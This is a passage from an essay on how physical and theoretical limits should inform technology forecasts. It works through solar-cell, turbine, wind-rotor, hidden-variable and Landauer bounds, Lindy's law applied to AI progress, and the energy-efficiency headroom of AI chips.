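Data rates have nevertheless kept rising, because engineers can change the channel. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,400 hertz and a signal 4,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 40,700 bits per second. The best modems designed for such lines reached 33,600. The next generation, introduced in 1998, received up to 56,000, because telephone companies had by then made most of the network digital. Internet providers could send data directly into the digital network, which avoided much of the noise from converting an analogue signal into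 digital form.

### Seeing past the diffraction limit

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe calculated that a light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than

*d* = wavelength / (2*NA*).

With green light of 500 nanometres and an excellent lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4, the resolution limit is about 180 nanometres. Most viruses are smaller than that, and proteins are only a few nanometres across. The limit exists because a lens blurs each point of light into a spot, and the spots from neighbouring points merge.

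Biologists often attach fluorescent molecules to the parts of a cell they want to see. If all these molecules glow at once, their spots overlap and Abbe's limit applies. In 1994, Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way to stop most of them glowing. One laser beam excites the molecules in a small spot. A second beam, shaped like a doughnut, makes those around the edge give up their energy before they can fluoresce, so only the ones in the middle still glow. Diffraction blurs both beams as usual, but the glowing region shrinks as the second beam gets stronger:

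*d* = wavelength / (2*NA* × √(1 + *I*/*I*s)).

*I* is the strength of the second beam, and *I*s is roughly the strength that stops half the molecules from fluorescing. If *I* is 99 times *I*s, the microscope can distinguish details of about 18 nanometres, ten times finer than without the second beam.

Another method, which several groups demonstrated in 2006, switches on a few scattered molecules at a time so that their blurred spots do not overlap. A computer can then locate the centre of each spot with an error much smaller than the spot's width. The error is about *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the spread of the spot and *N* is the number of photons recorded. With a spread of 100 nanometres and 400 photons, the error is 5 nanometres. The microscope repeats this for thousands of frames and combines the positions into one picture. Hell shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Eric Betzig and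 William Moerner for work on such methods.

The blurred spots in super-resolution microscopes are still as wide as Abbe's theory predicts. His limit on visible detail also assumed that neighbouring points shine at the same time, which these microscopes avoid. Their drawbacks include slow imaging and strong light that can damage living cells, and they need fluorescent molecules that an experimenter can switch on and off. Abbe's limit has been a good forecast for ordinary light microscopes for more than a century.

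### Heat engines, wind rotors and propellers

No engine has ever beaten the second-law limit, also called Carnot's limit after Sadi Carnot, the French engineer whose work of 1824 led to it. As in the solar calculation, it equals

1 − *T*cold / *T*hot,

with both temperatures in kelvin. The first gas turbine to generate public electricity, at Neuchâtel in Switzerland in 1939, took in gas at about 550 °C and had an efficiency of 17.4%. With surroundings at 15 °C, Carnot's formula allowed 65%.

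Designers have since raised both the efficiency and the limit. Gas now enters the best turbines at about 1,600 °C, above the melting point of the blades. Cooling air and ceramic coatings keep the metal intact. At that temperature the formula gives a limit of 85%. The best power stations, which also use the turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, reach about 64%.

The remaining gap of 21 percentage points overstates what designers can still gain. Carnot's formula assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature, but a gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air that starts at perhaps 430 °C and warms up as it burns. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures before and after burning, a perfect plant of this kind converts

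1 − *T*cold × ln(*T*₂/*T*₁) / (*T*₂ − *T*₁),

or about 76%, treating the heat capacity of the gas as constant. Moving from 64% to 76% would cut fuel use by 16%. Since 1939 efficiency has nearly quadrupled, and it cannot even double again. In this case a forecaster should expect slow progress, although the immediate difficulties are the strength of materials at high temperatures and the pollutants that form in very hot flames.

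The physicist Albert Betz published a similar bound for wind rotors in 1920. A rotor takes energy from the wind by slowing it down. If it slowed the air to a standstill, no more air could pass through, and if it did not slow the air at all, it would collect nothing. Let *b* be the speed of the air far behind the rotor as a fraction of its speed in front. The air crosses the rotor at the average of the two speeds, and the share of the wind's power that the rotor captures is

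½(1 + *b*)(1 − *b*²).

This is greatest when *b* is one third, and the share is then 16/27, or 59.3%. Good modern rotors capture between 45% and 50%.

Betz's limit has held, yet wind turbines have become vastly more powerful. A typical Danish turbine of the early 1980s, the Vestas V15, had a rotor 15 metres across and produced 55 kilowatts. The company's V236 has a 236-metre rotor and produces 15 megawatts. Its power is 273 times as great, and its rotor sweeps 248 times the area, so size accounts for nearly all of the difference. Betz's limit caps the power from each square metre of rotor but doesn't restrict the number of square metres. (It also assumes a bare rotor. A funnel-shaped casing can draw in extra air, and the share can then exceed 59.3% if the designer counts only the area of the rotor.)

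Engineers have also predicted a real barrier without having a strict bound. Henderson cites E. W. Constant's history of the jet engine, in which aeronautical engineers used basic physics to foresee the limits of piston engines. Propellers lose efficiency badly as their tips approach the speed of sound. The speed record for piston-engined aeroplanes rose only from 755 km/h in 1939 to about 855 km/h by 2017, whereas a British jet flew at 975 km/h in 1945. The engineers had correctly identified a limit on propellers, which did not apply to aircraft in general.

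### Which predictions people remember

These cases overrepresent declared limits that failed, because people write less about limits that have held, such as Carnot's. Henderson studied lithography because its survival was surprising, and people retell the story of the 1971 workshop because Weldon turned out to be wrong. A 1992 article in Physics Today noted that for two decades it had "seemed incredible to many observers" that chips could keep improving at the same rate.

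The historical record can greatly overstate how often declared limits fail if historians write more about the failures. Suppose experts declare 100 limits, of which 70 hold and 30 fail, and historians write about 80% of the limits that failed but only 10% of those that held. A reader will find 24 limits that failed and 7 that held, and conclude that 77% of declared limits fail, when the true figure is 30%.

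Undated claims make the bias worse. A single counterexample can disprove the claim that nobody will ever build a transistor smaller than some size, but the claim can never be confirmed because it has no deadline. Some apparent successes are also doubtful because, as Henderson points out, a belief in limits can fulfil itself by steering investment elsewhere. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have attributed the change to the wavelength of light, and few would have asked how far better lenses might have extended the optical method.

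Forecasters have also underestimated limits. Markov recalls that the semiconductor industry's roadmap predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Intel abandoned a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it produced too much heat in too small an area. A separate 2004 roadmap forecast quantum computers with 50 physical qubits, their basic units of information, by 2012. Markov attributes such errors to relying on solutions that nobody had yet developed and overlooking important limits. Someone who looked only at cases like these would conclude that forecasters take limits too lightly.

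Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same habit in arguments about forecasting in general, where defenders list predictions that came true and skeptics list famous failures. Several researchers have tried to correct this by scoring large sets of forecasts chosen without regard to the outcome.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computing and communication did. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate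 than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Predicted events were as likely to come early as late.

Muehlhauser's employer, a research funder then called Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and analyzed 423 of them statistically. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and again some events happened earlier than predicted and others later.

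The studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins did not find that events arrived earlier than predicted more often than later, a pattern one might expect if forecasters generally put too much faith in limits. But this is weak evidence against such a bias, because people who publish lists of coming inventions are probably not the ones who expect progress to stop. Muehlhauser also doubts how much anyone can learn from these studies. The original forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and he was not convinced by the random guesses that the two studies used as a baseline.

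None of the three studies reports separate results for claims about limits. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast: method, time frame, subject, publication type, origin and region covered. The documents included *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report which argued that finite resources would limit population and industry, but the analysis did not separate predictions of a ceiling from other predictions. Mullins also accepted only forecasts with a clear time frame, which excludes any claim that something will never happen. To find out how often declared limits hold, a researcher would have to collect them as people announced them, note the basis of each and the design it covered, and later check whether each one held.

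## How far a bound should move a forecast

Since nobody knows how often declared limits hold, a forecaster has to judge each one by the argument behind it. For a bound, that argument has the form

if *A*₁, *A*₂, … and *A*ₙ are all true, then the measure is at most *L*.

Any system that exceeds *L* must therefore break at least one of the assumptions, as tandem cells do by having more than one band gap. But this doesn't establish in advance which assumption will fail, or whether any will. The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. A famous proof in physics misled people for decades because hardly anyone examined its assumptions.

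### The proof against hidden variables

Measuring a particle's spin along some direction always gives one of two results, +1 or −1 in suitable units. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that hidden variables were impossible.

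The core of the argument needs only one particle, with spin *X* along one direction and spin *Y* along another at right angles to it. A physicist can measure *X* + *Y* by measuring the spin along the diagonal between the two directions and multiplying the result by √2. Each spin measurement gives +1 or −1, so *X* and *Y* are each +1 or −1, while *X* + *Y* is about +1.41 or −1.41.

Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. If hidden variables fix every result, the average for a particle with given hidden variables is its fixed value, so its value of *X* + *Y* must equal its value of *X* plus its value of *Y*. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 add to 2, 0 or −2, never to 1.41, so no hidden variables can meet that requirement.

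The mathematics is correct, and the assumption holds for averages over many particles. If their spins all point along the diagonal, *X* and *Y* each average 0.71, and *X* + *Y* is always 1.41. But nobody can measure *X* and *Y* together and add the results. Measuring *X* + *Y* requires a separate experiment with the magnet turned to a third direction. The three results for a single particle therefore don't have to add up, as long as the averages do.

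In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966), the physicist John Bell called this additivity "a quite peculiar property of quantum mechanical states" and saw no reason to require it of hidden states. He also built a simple model in which a hidden number determines every spin result and the averages still match quantum mechanics. David Bohm had published a much fuller hidden-variable theory in 1952.

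The philosopher Grete Hermann had found the same flaw in 1935. According to the biographical article *Grete Hermann* (2008), other scientists almost completely ignored her refutation for nearly 30 years and kept citing the proof. In 1963 two physicists still called the proof a "rather decisive answer."

The philosophers of physics Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks defend von Neumann, arguing that he was only defining what a sum means for quantities that nobody can measure together, and that a definition cannot be false. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's four assumptions already supplies a definition, so the rule about averages is a real assumption, which a hidden-variable theory can drop without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics. On either reading, a forecaster in 1940 who predicted that nobody would ever produce a hidden-variable theory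 would have been wrong.

Bell then examined a stronger argument that avoided von Neumann's assumption, and found that it tacitly assumed that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. Bell wrote that the danger was "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions."

### What a no-go theorem leaves open

Physicists call results of this kind no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, analyses them as contradictions between a goal and the proof's physical assumptions, the mathematics that expresses them, and the framework, such as a particular theory, in which the proof is set. Giving up the goal or any one of the other elements can remove the contradiction, and the theorem doesn't determine which to give up. Physicists have often given up the goal, because it is the only element nobody has yet established.

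Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. Some symmetries concern space and time. For example, the laws of physics are the same here as a mile away. Others, called internal symmetries, relate different kinds of particle, such as the proton and the neutron. In the 1960s many physicists hoped to merge both types into one larger symmetry. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved from five stated conditions that any combined symmetry would have to keep the two separate, and most work on the problem stopped.

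Between 1971 and 1974, three groups developed supersymmetry, which the Coleman–Mandula theorem had seemed to rule out even in theory. Coleman and Mandula had described symmetries with Lie algebras, the usual mathematics for the purpose, but had not listed this choice among their conditions. The three groups used a more general structure, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s. None of them was trying to get around the theorem, and none of their original papers mentioned it. Experiments have found no sign of supersymmetry in nature.

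Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first better understood as "go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to question. This is good advice for a researcher who can work on the problem for decades, but less helpful to a forecaster, who usually has a deadline. Bohm's theory appeared 20 years after von Neumann's proof, so a forecast for 1950 based on the proof would have been correct, even though the proof was badly flawed. Dardashti's examples are also theorems that physicists later circumvented, and the advice would look less promising if applied to theorems that have held, such as Carnot's.

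Engineers can also change the goal. In a 1989 passage reproduced in the blog post *what good are impossibility results*, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch thought that most developers would keep trying even after someone had proved their task impossible, because they have "some flexibility in their goals." In file compression, for example, no program can shrink every possible file without losing information, because there are fewer short files than long ones, and two different files would end up with the same compressed version. Programmers settled for shrinking the files people have, which contain a lot of repetition.

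### Five tests for a claimed limit

Before letting a claimed limit change a forecast, it makes sense to ask five questions about it:

1. Has anyone derived it from accepted laws or theorems?
2. Do its assumptions cover the rival designs?
3. Does it apply to the same quantity as the forecast?
4. Is the headroom small?
5. Is it still unbroken?

The quickest way to test a claimed limit is often to look for a working counterexample, since one is enough to refute the claim. The counterexample doesn't have to be a machine. Birds had always disproved the idea that nothing heavier than air could fly. But the fact that no technology has yet passed a claimed limit is only weak evidence for it, because the same was true of every ceiling that was later broken, at the time it was predicted.

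The question about rival designs takes the most work because it requires listing the alternatives, including those that exist only in laboratories, and checking each against the assumptions. The forecast of battery prices based on nickel and cobalt went wrong at this step, even though the forecasters knew about the cheaper chemistry that later took over. The Coleman–Mandula example suggests leaving some room for designs that nobody has thought of.

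How far a bound should move a forecast depends on how the remaining headroom compares with the forecast gain. A ceiling 5% above present performance is strong evidence against a forecast that performance will double, but it has no bearing on a forecast of a 2% rise.

Here are the tests applied to five forecasts:

| Limit, and the forecast based on it | Derived? | Covers rivals? | Same quantity? | Small headroom? | Unbroken? |
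|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon's 29.4% ceiling: silicon-only cells will stay below 30% | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shockley–Queisser limit: solar cells of every kind will stay below 34% | Yes | No | Yes | None left | No, tandem cells exceed it |
| Shockley–Queisser limit: solar panels will stop getting cheaper | Yes | No | No | No | No, tandem cells exceed it |
| Shannon's limit: codes for a fixed channel will barely improve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
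| "Coding is dead", 1971: codes will barely improve | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, at the time |

The entry for silicon is "mostly" because better light trapping might raise the ceiling. The two bad forecasts based on the Shockley–Queisser limit apply it to things it does not cover.

### Time to ceiling

If a limit passes the tests, a forecaster can work out how long the present rate of progress would take to use up the headroom. For a measure that rises by a fixed amount *r* each year from its present value *x*, the time to ceiling is

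(*L* − *x*) / *r*.

For a measure that doubles at regular intervals, it is

doubling time × log₂(*L*/*x*),

where the logarithm counts the doublings that remain.

The best silicon cell made by LONGi had an efficiency of 27.81% in April 2025 and 28.13% a year later, a gain of 0.32 percentage points. With a ceiling of 29.4%, the time remaining was

(29.4 − 28.13) / 0.32 = 4.0 years,

which gives spring 2030. The company has since raised the record to 28.29%, as Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reported in September. Only 1.11 points remain, and the answer depends heavily on which period supplies the rate:

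| Period | Gain per year | Time from 28.29% to 29.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2014 | 0.04 points | 28 years |
| 2014–2026 | 0.22 points | 5 years |
| April 2025–September 2026 | 0.34 points | 3.3 years |

None of these is a good prediction of when a silicon cell will reach 29.4%. Engineers may never get there, since that would mean removing every avoidable loss. The calculation does show that the record cannot keep rising at its recent rate much beyond the start of 2030. The ceiling is also slightly uncertain. The highest of the standard estimates, 29.56%, would add about half a year at the recent rate, and the 31.07% that Bhattacharya proposed for better light trapping would add almost five years.

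Exponential growth reaches even distant limits quickly. The world has nearly 3 terawatts of solar capacity, which doubles about every three years at the 2025 growth rate. Covering the Earth's whole surface, oceans included, with 22%-efficient panels would provide about 112,000 terawatts. That is about 37,000 times the present capacity, or 15.2 doublings, which would take 46 years. Using silicon panels at their 29.4% efficiency limit instead would allow growth to continue for little more than a year longer.

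Even without a theory of the solar market, we know that the growth of solar capacity must slow within half a century. That doesn't help an investor with a ten-year horizon much. If the world wanted no more than 80 terawatts, the present trend would have 14 years left. Choosing between 14 years and 46 requires an estimate of demand, which the physics of solar cells can't provide.

### Turning a limit into a probability

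How much should a forecaster's probability change when she learns of a limit? The numbers in this example are invented. She starts with a 50% chance that some technology will cross a threshold by 2035, and then learns of a bound that lies below the threshold. She thinks there is a 10% chance of escape, meaning that the derivation contains a mistake or that somebody will build a design outside its assumptions in time. If the bound applies, the technology cannot cross the threshold. If it doesn't, she has no reason to move from 50%. Her new estimate is

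0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

Now suppose the limit she learns about is instead unproven. A respected engineer warns that the technology is about to stall, but has no derivation. She believes engineers give such warnings for 60 of every 100 technologies that fail to cross a threshold of this kind, and for 40 of every 100 that succeed. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the technology is going to fail as if it is going to succeed, a ratio called the likelihood ratio. Given her starting estimate of 50%, 40 of every 100 such warnings would concern technologies that go on to succeed, so her estimate of success falls to 40%.

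| What she learns | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% |
| An unproven warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 40% |
| A bound with a 50% chance of escape | 25% |
| A bound with a 10% chance of escape | 5% |
| A bound with a 1% chance of escape | 0.5% |

Eight warnings, each with the same likelihood ratio, would lower her estimate to about 4%, but only if they were independent. Eight engineers who have all looked at the same disappointing results, or read each other's articles, provide much less evidence.

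The hardest part of using a bound is estimating the chance that a technology will get around it. For a flat cell with one absorbing material, 1% may be too high, because the limit rests on thermodynamics and has survived more than sixty years of attempts to build better cells. For solar cells in general, the chance is 100%, because tandem cells already exceed the limit. Most interesting cases fall between these two, and the estimate should depend on how much money people would make by getting around the bound, how many unusual designs they are already trying, and how carefully critics have checked the derivation. Before 1952, physicists would probably have put the chance of getting around von Neumann's proof far too low, because so few of them had checked it.

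The example also assumes that the original 50% still applies after an escape, which may be wrong. If the most likely escape is a much better design, the chance of crossing the threshold after an escape could be 80%, and the estimate would be 8% instead of 5%. But a new design may start out far behind the old one, as triple-junction cells have. Either way, the estimate can't be higher than the chance of escape.

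A bound above the threshold gives no direct reason to lower the estimate. It may even be a reason to raise the estimate, as Shockley and Queisser's limit was for anyone who had trusted the lower semiempirical limit.

### Lindy's law as a default

For many trends, nobody has found a bound close enough to matter, and forecasters disagree about what to assume instead. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposes *Lindy's law* for forecasters who can't work out the process behind a trend. Under this rule, they assume the process will continue for about as long as it already has.

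The idea is that an observer has no reason to think the present moment is special. Suppose you come across a geyser that, according to a sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. It is unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because that would mean you had arrived at the end of a very long interval. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite plausible.

To put numbers on this, suppose that you arrive at a random moment in the life of a trend, and that the trend is *t* years old. It will last for more than *s* years altogether only if you arrived in the first *t*/*s* of its life, and the probability of that is *t*/*s*. The chance that it ends within the next *r* years is therefore

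1 − *t* / (*t* + *r*).

Alexander applies this to progress in AI, counting from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Other periods follow from the same formula:

| Within | Chance that a seven-year trend ends |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 22% |
| 7 years | 50% |
| 21 years | 75% |
| 63 years | 90% |

The starting date is a matter of judgement, as Alexander acknowledges. Counting from 2017 would lower the two-year figure to 18%.

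This distribution has a median of seven more years but no finite mean. A total life of 14 to 28 years is half as likely as one of 7 to 14 years but twice as long on average, so the two ranges contribute equally to the mean. Each further doubling adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit.

That matters because people often state Lindy's law, as Alexander does at one point, as a claim about how long a trend will last "on average." If this means that the mean is seven more years, the trend needs a different distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond *s* years in total is (7/*s*)². The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median is only about three more years. The two readings therefore give near-term risks that differ by almost a factor of two. Alexander admits to not knowing what it would mean for AI progress to follow a Pareto distribution,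 as distributions of this kind are called.

### Objections to Lindy's law

The law is badly wrong for anything that wears out. A woman of 100 will not live to 200. A defender could reply that the law is meant for cases of ignorance, and we know how long people live. But then a forecaster has to decide whether a trend is more like a geyser or a person, and anyone who could decide that would already know a good deal about whether the trend was approaching a limit.

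It is also doubtful that we observe a trend at a random point in its life, because people tend to notice a trend once it has become large. If the number of people following a trend doubles every year until it suddenly ends, about half of the attention it ever receives comes in its final year, so a typical observer arrives late. This objection has some force for AI, which far more people follow now than in 2019. It weakens the case for treating 2026 as a random year in the trend's life, but it doesn't show that the trend is about to end.

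Another objection is that a long trend is often a series of S-curves, one for each technology. The age of the trend may then matter less than how reliably inventors have found the next technology. Alexander's own example is the airspeed record, which rose with propellers, then turbojets, then ramjets, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Similarly, a series of inventions cut the price of nails by about 90% between the late 18th century and the middle of the 20th, and it has not fallen since.

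A forecaster could also count changes of technology instead of years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) as the chance of another success after *n* successes and no failures. After two successful changes of technology, the rule gives the airspeed record a 75% chance of a third. That change has not come because, in Alexander's account, nobody had enough economic reason to pay for it. One failure at those odds is weak evidence against the rule, but it shows that these formulas leave out a lot, including economic incentives.

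Even a modest amount of knowledge about a technology should outweigh rules of thumb such as Lindy's law. Silicon solar cells have been improving since Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical one in 1954, so Lindy's law gives a median of another 72 years of improvement. At the recent rate of 0.34 percentage points a year, their efficiency would then exceed 50%. The 29.4% ceiling rules this out, and a forecaster who knows about it should expect the present rate to last only a few more years.

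Alexander asks anyone who predicts that AI will level off below some worrying level either to provide a model of the process or to explain why Lindy's law is not their default. That seems fair, but people who are confident that progress will continue have the same obligation. Under the law, a seven-year trend has an even chance of ending within seven years, which doesn't strongly support confidence in either direction.

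### Deutsch's principle

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch defends a more sweeping default, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. He argues that if some physical change remained impossible no matter what anyone knew, there would have to be a reason for this regularity, and that reason would itself be a law of nature.

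Someone who says that no machine will ever do a certain thing, and means it literally, is claiming that a law of nature prevents it. It is reasonable to ask which law, and the question is a useful challenge to unproven limits. But the law could be one that nobody has discovered. Before Carnot, an engineer who knew of no law limiting the efficiency of steam engines could not safely have concluded that there was none.

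A forecaster also can't get dates or prices from the principle. Physicists can already turn other elements into gold in particle accelerators, but the process costs so much more than mining that it has had no effect on the gold market. No physical law ruled out Robert Gallager's error-correcting codes in 1962, but engineers had to wait about three decades for electronics cheap enough to run them. Deutsch also holds that nobody can predict what people will discover, so nobody can predict when the condition "given the right knowledge" will be met. A forecaster can therefore accept the whole argument and still think that something physically possible probably won't happen by 2035.

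## Physical limits on computing and what they imply for AI

The best-known physical limit on computing concerns heat. In 1961, the year of Shockley and Queisser's paper, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, a unit of information that is either 0 or 1. Physicists call this amount the Landauer limit. It equals

*kT* ln 2,

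where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin it comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a full one-terabyte drive would have to release only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by two millimetres.

### Why erasing a bit costs energy

Erasing a memory cell sets it to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. But the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the erased information, as Lloyd puts it, "has to go somewhere." It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, where nobody can recover it. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least *k* ln 2, which at temperature *T* means at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

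In the 1950s, John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must dissipate at least this much energy. Landauer showed that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input, and there is no minimum. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs, so the operation has lost information.

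Nobody tested Landauer's limit for about fifty years, and some physicists and philosophers doubted it. Erasing one bit releases far too little heat to measure directly, but experimenters learned to calculate it from the movements of a single particle. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the first such test. A laser held a glass bead, 2 micrometres across, in one of two neighbouring traps in water, with the left trap representing 0 and the right one 1. To erase the bit, the team weakened the laser so that the bead could hop between traps, pushed it to the left by moving the water, and restored the laser's power. The slower they did this, the closer the average heat came to the limit. At most about 95% of the erasures succeeded, because the bead sometimes hopped back at the end.

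Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They photographed a particle every 10 milliseconds and used electric forces to make it move as if it were in two traps with a higher barrier between them. Extrapolated to very slow erasure, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*, compared with the 0.69 *kT* that theory predicts. In a control run, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side, which erased nothing and took only 0.05 *kT* of work. The control makes the experiment much more convincing because it shows that the work was due to the erasure and not to handling the particle.

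The limit applies to averages, and single erasures sometimes take less work than the limit. Faster erasure takes more work. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, the work above the limit was inversely proportional to the time taken, and by their fitted formula an erasure within 10% of the limit would take about five minutes. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) extended the tests to tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory than a bead in water.

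### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase. One way to avoid erasing is to replace AND with a three-input operation that leaves the first two inputs unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Because the first two inputs are unchanged, repeating the operation restores the starting state.

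A long calculation done this way leaves many intermediate results in memory, and erasing them would dissipate the energy the method was meant to save. In 1973 Charles Bennett found that a computer could clear these results without erasing them by copying the answer into blank memory and then running the whole calculation backwards. The magazine *Works in Progress* compares this to a hiker retracing her steps and removing every sign that she was there. Frank (2019) argues in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* that such reversible computing makes "potentially unlimited long-term improvements" in efficiency possible.

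Engineers have only begun to achieve the energy savings possible with reversible computing. Frank now works for Vaire Computing, a London company whose Ice River test chip combines reversible logic with voltages that rise and fall gradually, which lets the circuit recover part of its energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. FirstPrinciples, a science site, reports theoretical gains of up to 4,000-fold and says Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

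The main drawback is speed. Running circuits of this kind at half speed roughly halves the energy lost in each operation, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip with half the energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a buyer would spend $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500 on electricity. The second chip would be easier to justify if chips sold for close to what they cost to make.

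### The most a kilogram of matter could compute

Lloyd's limits cover reversible computers too. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the time is shorter if the system has more energy. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most

2*E* / (*πħ*)

operations per second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. If *E* is the entire energy of one kilogram of matter, *mc*², the result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Packed into one litre, the kilogram could store about 10³¹ bits. Using many processors at once doesn't help, because each would have a smaller share of the energy and would run proportionally slower.

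An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. If speeds doubled every two years, reaching Lloyd's limit would take more than two centuries. Almost all of a real computer's energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. Forecasters looking only a few decades ahead can therefore ignore this limit.

### How far present chips are from the limits

The Landauer limit is much closer. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, estimates the headroom in three steps:

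1. One joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures at the Landauer limit.
2. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses 8. Allowing a little for intermediate steps gives 10 erasures per operation, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
3. Chips in March 2025 managed about 10¹³ operations per joule.

The ratio is 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

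The figure of 10 erasures per operation is the roughest of these inputs. Ordinary circuits erase information at many internal steps, and if each operation took 1,000 erasures, the headroom would shrink to 30,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, because random heat can otherwise flip it. Forethought calls its work a rough note.

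About 200-fold of this improvement lies within present chip technology, according to Ho and colleagues, all three of whom worked at the research group Epoch AI. They add up the energy that an operation uses in transistors and in wires:

energy per operation = *N* × (*Q* + *C* × *L* × *V*²).

*N* is the number of transistors that switch, each of which also charges a wire, and *Q* is the energy each transistor uses to switch. *C* is the capacitance of each metre of wire (the charge it takes up per volt), *L* is the length of each wire and *V* is the voltage. Ho and colleagues chose a range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 for *N*, and drew random values from the ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as much circuitry, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule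 on 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

Estimating the time to the ceiling requires a doubling time, and the latest measured one is 2.7 years. Ho and colleagues cite this figure both for computers since 2000 and for AI-type chips over the 15 years to 2023.

| Ceiling | Headroom | Doublings | Time at 2.7 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
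| Present technology, from the H100 of 2022 | 207-fold | 7.7 | 21 years |
| Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per operation, from 2025 | 30,000-fold | 14.9 | 40 years |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation, from 2025 | 3 million-fold | 21.5 | 58 years |

At the measured rate, present technology would reach its energy-efficiency limit around 2043, and chips would reach the Landauer limit around 2083. The first date is uncertain by about six years either way because the estimates by Ho and colleagues typically vary by a factor of five. Starting from Forethought's figure of 10¹³ instead of the H100 also gives about 2043, if that figure refers to 8-bit numbers.

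The 207-fold ceiling is less secure than the Landauer limit. It depends on chosen values for voltages and wire lengths, much as the 1972 limit on transistors depended on a chosen electric field. It also applies only to digital chips that erase information, move it as electric charge and keep memory separate from logic, which excludes reversible logic, light-based connections and computing inside the memory. But Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and left out the longer ones to memory, so real chips may stop improving before they reach the ceiling.

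### Why a limit on operations per joule is not a limit on intelligence

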